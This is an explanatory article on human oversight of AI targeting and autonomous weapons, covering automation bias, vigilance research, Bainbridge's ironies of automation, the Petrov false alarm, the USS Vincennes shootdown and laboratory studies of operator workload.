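# Human oversight of AI weapons: operator limits, overreliance and unintended effects

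## What it means to oversee an AI weapon

Human oversight of AI weapons is the work that operators, analysts and commanders do to catch the mistakes of automated weapons and targeting software. In one invented case, a drone films a truck on a farm track at dusk. The truck is carrying long irrigation pipes, but image-recognition software labels it a rocket launcher with 91 per cent confidence and adds it to a list of possible targets. An analyst with thirty more vehicles in the queue looks at the picture for a few seconds and confirms the label. A second officer finds no protected building nearby. A commander approves the strike, and a missile destroys the truck and kills the farmer driving it.

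Three people had a chance to stop that attack, and each of them formally followed the procedure. Armed forces point to people in such roles when asked how they will prevent this kind of mistake. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A study of AI in targeting by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, opens with that quotation. His promise leaves open the harder question of when a person catches a machine's error and when they only appear to.

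### One attack, step by step

Launching the missile was the last of many decisions. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners and argued that militaries select targets over several phases of planning, much of it far from any weapon. Ekelhof estimated that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the work. In its joint targeting doctrine, the Department of Defense (2018) divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Seven steps suit the truck example better because they separate the points at which software can now do part of the job.

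Detection comes first, and it is where people most need help. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Software therefore scans the imagery first. In Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software, a possible target appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen. The analyst can dismiss the box, keep watching it or send another sensor to look, but the screen doesn't show what the software missed.

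The next step is to identify the object. The software proposes a label, and a person confirms or corrects it. US doctrine calls for three results at this stage: a positive identification, a location precise enough to hit, and an estimate of how long the target will remain open to attack. If radar data or intercepted calls are available and there is time, the analyst can compare them with the picture. It is harder to check why the software chose the label. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, note that in many learning systems the path from input to output is difficult to follow, so an analyst may be unable to find out which features of the truck produced the 91 per cent. The truck case went wrong at this step, and everyone afterwards took the label as given.

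Nomination makes the object a candidate for attack. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how the most capable current models might do this. The system would combine intercepted conversations, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, showing a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian damage for each entry. People could remove an entry or move it down. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has already structured the choice by the time a person reviews the list, since the person chooses among the entries on the screen.

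Staff next confirm that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire), and that no restriction protects it. They also estimate the harm to civilians and match a weapon to the target. Software can do much of the looking-up and arithmetic. Maven, for example, ranks the available weapons for a strike and lets users compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. A person can reject the target at this stage on any of these grounds, but none of them would have saved the farmer. The officer was right that a rocket launcher in an empty field is a lawful target, but the target had been wrongly labelled as a rocket launcher.

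Approval belongs to a commander, or to an officer who holds the commander's authority. This person can approve, refuse, wait or ask for another look, but often sees only a recommendation with a few options and little of the raw evidence. US doctrine also allows a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process" when one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on an unpublished April 2026 edition of the doctrine, which allows AI to start some steps in the targeting process under a human supervisor. Under the earlier rules, an operator started every step. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

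After the order to fire, the crew are supposed to keep checking the target until the engagement ends. Whether they can act on a late doubt depends on the weapon. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, but an operator can steer some missiles away in the last seconds if the video link holds.

The last step is assessment, another of Maven's core functions according to Defense One (2026). The first assessment in US doctrine confirms that the weapon hit the target and estimates the damage. By that measure, the strike on the truck was a success. Unless somebody checks again what the truck was, the mistake enters the records as a destroyed launcher and counts as a success for the software.

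### In the loop, on the loop

The software that labelled the truck is a decision-support system. It analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person may accept or reject. Some of these systems only collect and present information. Others forecast what an enemy will do, and the most ambitious recommend a course of action. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that the word "support" can mislead because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement.

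An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People still make choices about its use, but earlier. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes systems now in development for which operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area where the weapon may strike. In the autonomous version of the farm case, a commander sends an armed drone over the valley to attack rocket launchers, and the drone detects a target, identifies it and fires within seconds. No person sees the truck before the explosion. People exercised any judgement about the strike beforehand, when they chose the valley and hour and when they tested the drone's software months earlier.

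A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot make any attack without their approval, and on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while they watch and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also lists weapons with the human out of the loop, which select and engage targets with no further intervention. US policy treats a guided missile that homes in on a target a human has picked as semi-autonomous, with the human in the loop.

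The practical difference is that when the operator does nothing, through distraction or indecision, a weapon with a person in the loop does not attack, while a weapon with a person on the loop does. Having a person on the loop makes sense against incoming missiles, when hesitation may sink the ship, but it requires much more attention from the operator. Usage varies, though. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* objects that different groups use competing definitions and routinely conflate the categories.

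Neither phrase describes how well the person does the job. An officer who approves every recommendation within three seconds counts as in the loop but provides almost no oversight. Nadibaidze and colleagues report a widespread concern that people in such posts become "rubber stamps", especially in fast-moving battles.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking for oneself. For example, an analyst notices sprinkler heads on the truck's tubes but still confirms "rocket launcher" because the software is usually right. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe two common forms in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine raised no alert, as when a radar operator overlooks a drone in plain view on the screen. A commission error is acting on a machine's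 wrong advice, as when an air-defence crew shoots down a friendly jet because the system classified it as a missile.

People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. For example, a crew that has had two false alarms might ignore a third warning when the missile is real. Kahn and colleagues include a naval case in which bias against the automation caused the harm.

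The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as much as its accuracy in the current conditions justifies. An analyst with calibrated trust accepts the software's tank labels in open desert, where it has a good record, but examines each one in a town, where it does not. This requires situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a drone operator with situation awareness sees people leave a building, understands that they are a family heading for a shelter, and expects them to be inside the blast radius within a minute.

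A commission error does not by itself prove automation bias. Suppose the software labels 95 vehicles in 100 correctly and an analyst working alone manages 85. An analyst who accepts every label will pass on five errors in a hundred, while one who ignores the software will make fifteen. An analyst who overrules the software on a hunch may well make things worse. Human checking improves on the software only if the analyst can find most of the five bad labels without rejecting many of the 95 good ones. In a real case that Kahn describes, the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the take-off angle more reliably than they can, though they still monitor the launch.

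### What effective oversight requires

For that, the person needs five things: independent information, time, competence, the authority to refuse and a way to stop the system.

Independent information is evidence about the target that did not pass through the same software or come from the same sensor. The analyst in the farm case had only the image that had led the software to its error. Looking at it again was somewhat useful, but phoning someone who knew the valley would have been far more useful. Three members of the US Congress tried to make this condition law in July 2026. Their bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the law's first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

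*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a US Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people who used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 made all of these decisions, each would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If three people had to look at every target, as they did with the truck, each would have 24 seconds. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the same worry about speed from a hearing in Washington that September. Software can also free people from clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that before such tools his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent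 analysing it. Whether the saved time improves oversight depends on whether commanders use it to check targets or to process more of them.

A competent analyst has to know what a rocket launcher looks like from above, and also that the software does badly at dusk, for example, or with farm machinery. Some soldiers do learn the software's weaknesses. Probasco recounts how troops using Maven in exercises noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways fear that analysts' skill at recognizing targets will fade, because people who defer to recommendations day after day get little practice at making the assessment themselves.

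An analyst must be able to refuse a strike in practice. Even with a reject button, an analyst will soon learn to approve strikes if a superior demands a written reason for each rejection but none for an approval. Doubt has to be enough to delay a strike, because a person with four seconds of video can seldom prove that a truck is harmless.

Being able to stop the system depends partly on engineering. US policy, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, calls for weapons that complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that otherwise break it off or ask the operator for further input. An operator's stop command needs a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. With decision-support software, rejecting one result doesn't stop the software from repeating the error. If the analyst had spotted the pipes and rejected the label, one farmer would have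 lived, but the same software would have gone on analysing every other farm in the region. To stop the error from recurring, somebody has to connect that rejection with others like it and be able to take the software out of use in the middle of a campaign.

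## People as monitors of machines: from wartime radar to the USS Vincennes (1940s to 1988)

In 1943, Royal Air Force radar operators searching the sea for German submarines from aircraft kept missing submarines that showed up on their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. His work was the first systematic study of how well a person can watch a display on which almost nothing happens.

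### The clock test

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the simple device Mackworth built to stand in for a radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step a second. Now and then it jumped two steps, which was the signal volunteers had to report. There were 12 signals in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements. Some volunteers watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break in between.

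Detection fell fastest in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Shalev calls the decline drastic, but the National Academies put it at about 10 per cent after 30 minutes. A tired watchkeeper would then miss roughly one in ten of the signals that a fresh one would catch, which might be tolerable in a warehouse but is serious when the signal is a submarine.

A half-hour break fully restored performance. In another version, volunteers on a two-hour watch also had to listen for a telephone. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but when it came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder, their detections rose sharply. Mackworth also told some volunteers to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft would enter a danger zone. This made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, treats the phone call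 as an interruption, like the break, and adds that telling people how well they were doing also helped. Armed forces can therefore do more to keep watchkeepers alert by rotating them than by briefing them sternly.

Psychologists still disagree about why watchkeepers miss signals. They may see less well, grow less willing to report a doubtful signal, or stop looking. False alarms help to separate the first two explanations. Somebody who becomes more cautious makes fewer correct reports and fewer false ones, whereas somebody who sees less well makes fewer correct reports without the same drop in false ones. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found growing caution, and in the same year Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a faster task, found a loss of sensitivity. People who have stopped looking report nothing, which in the data resembles a mixture of the two. A commander can tell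 a cautious operator that false reports do little harm, but that won't help an operator who has stopped paying attention.

The clock test also has limits as a guide to other monitoring work. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972), written for the US Navy's research office, pooled 37 studies of how well people detect simple visual signals. With stationary signals, the decline in detection was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Teichner attributed the larger declines with moving signals to tired eyes. He also criticized the studies because most volunteers had hardly any practice and few experimenters had properly measured how well they could detect the signal before the watch began. Busier displays, with several targets or some clutter, tended to produce a smaller decline. Mackworth's result therefore applies best to quiet posts, such as an early-warning bunker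 or a screen showing an autonomous weapon that seldom makes a mistake.

### Ironies of automation

By the early 1980s computers were running large parts of power stations, chemical plants and airliners, with people standing by in case something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what job this left them. She was writing mainly about process plants, but her argument also applies to any weapon whose crew must step in when the automation fails.

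Designers regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the operator's work as they can. But they can only automate what they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the tasks that were too difficult to automate, often with little support. The operator also has to cope with the designers' own errors, which stay in the system.

The operator meanwhile gets worse at the job. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot and made it swing back and forth. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a novice again when it fails, and the unusual conditions then require more skill than normal. Knowledge fades too, because people remember what they use and learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.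 Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Forty years later, Rosen and Anderson-Samways raised the same concern about target analysts.

Even a skilled operator needs time to learn the current state of a process. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from a computer immediately doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

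Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, called it impossible for even a highly motivated person to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. The clock test doesn't support a claim that strong, because the volunteers went on catching many of the signals. The difficulty of monitoring is still a good reason to give the job to an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

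Bainbridge called it an impossible task for a person to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The person can't follow each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make these decisions, it is unclear what the person should judge by.

That claim is too broad, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a person can notice sprinkler heads on something the machine has labeled a rocket launcher without searching the whole valley. The objection is strongest when the monitor sees only the machine's output or has no time to check other evidence. The paper's argument also rests mostly on industrial experience, with few measurements, so it explains how oversight can fail but not how often.

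The remedies all have drawbacks. Alarms help, but a wall of flashing red lights confuses people. Operators can run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Designers can have the computer make decisions by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even when this is less efficient. They should also make automation fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault hides it until it is hard to control. Bainbridge thought it was useless for a person to take over when a failure unfolds within seconds. Such a system needs a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, designers should not build the system. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training,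 because its operators rarely get to practise.

### Petrov's false alarm

In September 1983, a few months after Bainbridge revised the paper, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a computerised early-warning system reported American missiles on their way. He correctly judged the alarm to be false and did not pass it up as an attack, which is something the paper suggests people are badly placed to do. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who call for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Petrov in mind.

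Petrov had information beyond the computer's report. In later interviews he explained that the system showed only five missiles, while his training had led him to expect a first strike with many more. Ground radar had detected nothing. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and did not fully trust it. His training and the ground radar gave him information independent of the system that raised the alarm, which the analyst in the farm case lacked.

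Petrov's one correct decision is weak evidence that people reliably catch false alarms. An officer who disbelieved every alarm would have made the same decision, and would also have ignored a real attack. Measuring reliability would require records of all the officers who faced a false alarm, including any who got it wrong, and of how the same officers treated true alarms. No such records exist for nuclear attack. Petrov thought that his colleagues, who were career soldiers, would have reported the missiles.

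### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded what it tracked, so investigators could compare the data, second by second, with what the crew had said. The account below relies mainly on the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The Aegis recordings are the report's strongest evidence. Witnesses contradicted the recordings and sometimes one another, and the investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had neither the flight recorder nor the wreckage.

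The crew had reasons to expect trouble. They had been exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats since 06:43 GMT. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners and military aircraft shared, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, the USS Stark. The airliner took off 27 minutes late and headed towards the Vincennes. The table shows the recorded data alongside what happened on board, with distances in nautical miles.

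| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | New aircraft, 47 miles away | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor has checked the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First radio warning, on a military distress frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor reports a possible F-14; one of the ship's guns jams |
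| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its command that it means to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft) |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire; a military-channel warning addresses an "Iranian F-14" |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, then 14 miles, 12,000 feet | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending; Rogers decides to fire |
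| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch; 8 miles, 13,500 feet at impact | Two missiles destroy the airliner |

The F-14 identification came from a stray signal. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radar's query with a code. Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit, and Aegis never recorded any other code from it. However, the identification supervisor was also using a separate query unit, which picked up replies from a fixed patch of sky. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the unit stayed trained on the airfield while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground may well have answered. The unit displayed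 Mode II code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 to all stations, and another crew member typed "F-14" beside the track on the large display. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but this changed nobody's mind. An officer called out that it might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but this didn't change anyone's mind either. When the aircraft did not answer their warnings, the crew took that as one more sign of hostility, although Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the civilian distress channel.

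The second error concerned altitude. The airliner climbed the whole way, and Rogers received correct figures until it was about 15 miles off. Then the coordinator began reporting that it was descending and speeding up, though his own console would have shown a steady climb. By the end he was yelling. Rogers's senior air-defence adviser had the same readout on his console and didn't check it. He later testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the men making the reports. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large display he was using could not show altitude. He decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft.

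Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The tapes showed that the aircraft reached this height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell toward the sea. That may explain the altitude they remembered, but not the reports of a descent before the launch. The ship at first reported that it had shot down an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then told the public that the airliner had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The airliner had actually been climbing inside the corridor, at a lower speed. Without the tapes, the crew's sincere but false account might well have been accepted.

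The airliner's track number also caused confusion. The airliner first appeared on the data link between the ships as track 4474 and then became track 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up the old number for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away. Later writers have suggested that somebody on the Vincennes mistook that aircraft's data for the airliner's. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 on the link, and ruled out a mix-up there. The other aircraft was also at 11,900 feet, well above 7,800. But the investigators could not recover what Rogers and his closest advisers had called up on their displays, so the record doesn't completely rule out the theory.

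Because the testimony differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They described "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. Someone convinced that a fighter is beginning its attack, for example, expects it to dive. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and nobody could test their diagnosis.

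Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator might have called out only the range, which really was falling, and that others might have taken the figures for altitude, or that he might have misread his console and swapped the two. The ship's organisation made either mistake harder to catch. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and put an inexperienced officer in that officer's old post. The coordinator thought the new officer was weak and took the lead, over a voice channel so busy that people struggled to speak on it.

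### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

The inquiry into the Vincennes does not support the frequent claim that the crew rejected a machine that was right. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. But in his endorsement of the inquiry's report, Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that people still had to make that decision. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. A Mode III code did not prove that an aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed airline routes. An operator following procedure assigned the first label, "unknown, assumed enemy".

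The crew therefore had no assessment from Aegis to reject. But the system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route with a Mode III code and no military one, which suggested an airliner. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an unknown aircraft was not hostile. He also thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

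The Vincennes case is a poor fit for algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a computer's advice, because the ship's computer gave the crew no advice to reject. Within about three minutes, the crew trusted the query unit too much, accepting a stray code without asking where it had come from, and then ignored a correct altitude on their own consoles. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, by contrast, the computer did give a verdict, but an incorrect one.

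The inquiry's reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been presumed hostile, that it could still have attacked from 13,000 feet, and that Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Events aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, lend some support to Crist's view. Its captain saw an aircraft at 11,000 feet with no detectable radar emissions, and decided it was no threat after considering how close it would come and how such aircraft had behaved before. Some of his operators took it for a "Haj flight", the crews' name for this regular Iran Air service. Unlike the Vincennes, however, the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

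Fogarty recommended changing the query unit so that it followed the selected aircraft, and looking at ways to show altitude on the large display. Those changes would address two specific faults, but the way the false report spread is harder to fix. Crowe noted that the three other crew members who backed the coordinator's claim that the aircraft was descending might not have reached that conclusion independently. Rogers heard the same thing from several people and had no quick way to find out whether they had all got it from one man.

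## Measuring overreliance and overload in the laboratory (1990s and 2000s)

The inquiry into the Vincennes could not rerun those seven minutes with another crew or a better display, so nobody could say for certain which fault had mattered most. Psychologists with a flight simulator can repeat a scenario with different people and equipment. They decide when the machine fails, know the right answer, and can give a computer aid to only half their volunteers. In the 1990s they used this method to study how people miss a machine's mistakes. In the following decade, engineers working with the US military studied how many machines one person could supervise.

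### Missing the failures of a steady machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple aircraft simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. The volunteers steered by hand, managed the fuel and monitored an automatic routine that detected malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the volunteers had to catch those themselves. For some volunteers the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, and for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

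After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The researchers called this complacency. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

Parasuraman's volunteers could monitor well enough, but stopped doing so when steering and managing fuel became more pressing. Their lapses came from these competing tasks rather than from boredom, as in Mackworth's clock test. Neglecting the monitoring was partly sensible, since a person with three jobs has to neglect something, and a machine that has behaved the same way for 20 minutes is a natural choice. A commander who gives a bored monitor extra duties to keep them awake may therefore simply replace one cause of missed failures with the other.

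### The reliability paradox

The 1993 experiment compared machines of constant reliability with machines whose reliability varied, and some of the constant ones had low reliability. It does not show that people monitor a machine less well the more reliable it is, though it is sometimes cited as proof of this. That claim needs other evidence. Part of that evidence comes from *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a review of research on operators who control several drones, in which Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) noted that people trust a machine more, and use it more, as its reliability rises. Rare errors also give people little practice at spotting them and few reminders to look for them. Software that is right 99 times in 100 makes errors about as often as the pointer on Mackworth's clock made a double jump.

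The figures below are invented, but they show how this could work for an analyst who checks 1,000 labels.

| Software accuracy | Errors by the software | Share the analyst catches | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 per cent, alert analyst | 100 | 80 per cent | 20 |
| 99 per cent, relaxed analyst | 10 | 20 per cent | 8 |
| Back to 90 per cent in new conditions, analyst still relaxed | 100 | 20 per cent | 80 |

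Better software reduces the number of errors that get through from 20 to 8, so the paradox doesn't justify using worse software. But each error is now four times as likely to get past the analyst. A planner who still assumed that the analyst would catch 80 per cent of errors would expect two to get through instead of eight. The third row shows the most dangerous case, because the software has become less accurate and the analyst has had no reason to notice. The number of missed errors can also rise when the software becomes slightly more accurate, if the analyst then pays much less attention.

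One experiment in the review came close to this with simulated combat drones. The drones proposed a plan, including which targets to attack, and the operator could accept it, reject it or submit another. Operators killed more non-targets at the higher levels of automation. According to the researcher, R. D. Dunlap, they had become used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals".

In other studies that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, operators trusted unreliable automation less and had to do more of the work themselves, so they could handle fewer drones. An armed force therefore can't solve overreliance by making its software fail more often, but it could show operators staged failures, one of the remedies designers later took up.

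### Wrong advice beside working instruments

Complacency explains how people miss an error when no alarm sounds. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) also tested what people do when the computer gives them a wrong answer. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and half had only their instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect.

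The students without the computer did better at monitoring. Those with it made omission errors, and they made commission errors even when working instruments in front of them showed that the computer was wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that their response rate was far below that of the students who used only instruments.

The students in this experiment had correct readings on the screen and did not use them, much as the coordinator on the Vincennes reported a descent while his console showed a climb. Overseers need independent information, but displaying it does not ensure that they use it. An armed force that wants its analysts to compare a software label with a radar track therefore has to give them time to do so and make sure that they do.

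The result doesn't mean that people do better without computers in general. The group without the computer set a high standard because a student can read a few gauges unaided. Nobody can review a day of satellite imagery unaided, so the fair comparison there is between an analyst who accepts the software's labels and one who checks them.

One explanation researchers give for these errors is that the operator's attention moves elsewhere, as in Parasuraman's experiment. Another is that people accept the computer's answer instead of looking for evidence. Reading several gauges and working out what they mean takes effort, while a recommendation is ready to use and usually right. Following it is a mental shortcut that can fail in unusual cases. The person who confirmed "rocket launcher" in the farm case may never have asked what else a truck with long tubes could be.

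Operators can also feel that they share responsibility with the computer. People often put less effort into a task when others are doing it too, and an operator may treat a computer as a colleague who has already checked. Adding more people may not help, because each can assume that somebody else checked properly. The evidence for this explanation is less direct, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

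Parasuraman and Manzey saw complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. They found both in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions could not prevent automation bias. This is discouraging for armed forces, which usually respond to human error with more training, though training may still reduce the bias even if it cannot prevent it. Parasuraman's own experiment also shows that conditions matter a great deal, because people whose automation kept changing caught many more of its failures.

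### Slow to take over

People who notice a failure still have to work out what is going on. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave volunteers a navigation task and an expert system, software that applies rules taken from specialists. After the system failed, volunteers with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the software was working.

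Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who follows a guide through a strange city sees the same streets as the guide but may not be able to find the way back. The slower decisions in the experiment would do little harm to a navigator with ten minutes to spare, but an air defence operator may have only seconds, and the same delay could use up all of them. The experiment also supports Bainbridge's argument that an operator cannot simply take over from a computer on demand.

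### Twelve missiles and sixteen

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT and a former Navy pilot, studied a different limit, which was how many weapons an operator can keep track of even if they are willing to check and know how. This mattered to the US Navy because newer Tomahawk cruise missiles could receive a new target in flight.

Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, but the operators had to redirect them to urgent targets that appeared along the way, while also answering other requests. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, report that performance and situation awareness were both significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets arrived every four minutes or every two. Air traffic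 controllers show a similar decline at around 16 or 17 aircraft.

Operators who spent more than about 70 per cent of their time actively working performed much worse. Operators need spare time to deal with surprises, but a commander who sees one idle for a quarter of the shift may conclude that the operator could take on a few more missiles.

Twelve is not a general limit, however. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared the largest number of vehicles that operators had controlled effectively in various simulations. The table gives most of their results and the levels of automation they assigned afterwards.

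| Simulated task | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small drone, little help | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small drones with autopilot | Software, with approval | Operator | 2 |
| Drones with a decision aid | Software, with approval or a veto | Software proposes, operator approves | 4 |
| Armed drones attacking air defences | Software, with approval | Software offers options or one proposal | 5 |
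| Munitions that search a wide area | Software alone | Software proposes, operator approves or can veto | 8 |
| Air traffic control | Software, with a veto | None | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Software alone | Software proposes, operator approves | 12 |

The number of missiles or vehicles one operator can control rises with automation, mostly because operators no longer have to navigate. The Tomahawk operators still approved the software's proposals. But the studies defined control differently, and observers usually judged whether performance was acceptable. An operator who was counted as controlling twelve missiles had not necessarily checked twelve targets with the care that a lawful attack requires.

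### Approval against a veto

Under what engineers call management by consent, the software acts only after the operator approves. If approving every action takes too long, the software can instead act unless the operator objects, which is called management by exception. The two correspond roughly to having a person in the loop and on the loop. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, compared several arrangements using simulated armed drones.

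Twelve people took part, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers. Each supervised four drones attacking air defences in two half-hour sessions. One session had 7 unexpected changes of plan and the other had 13. One group had a table of times and targets, and a second had the same information as a coloured timeline. A third group also had software that marked upcoming busy periods and suggested changes. These three groups had to arm and fire the weapons themselves. In the fourth group, the software armed and fired once the conditions were met, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action.

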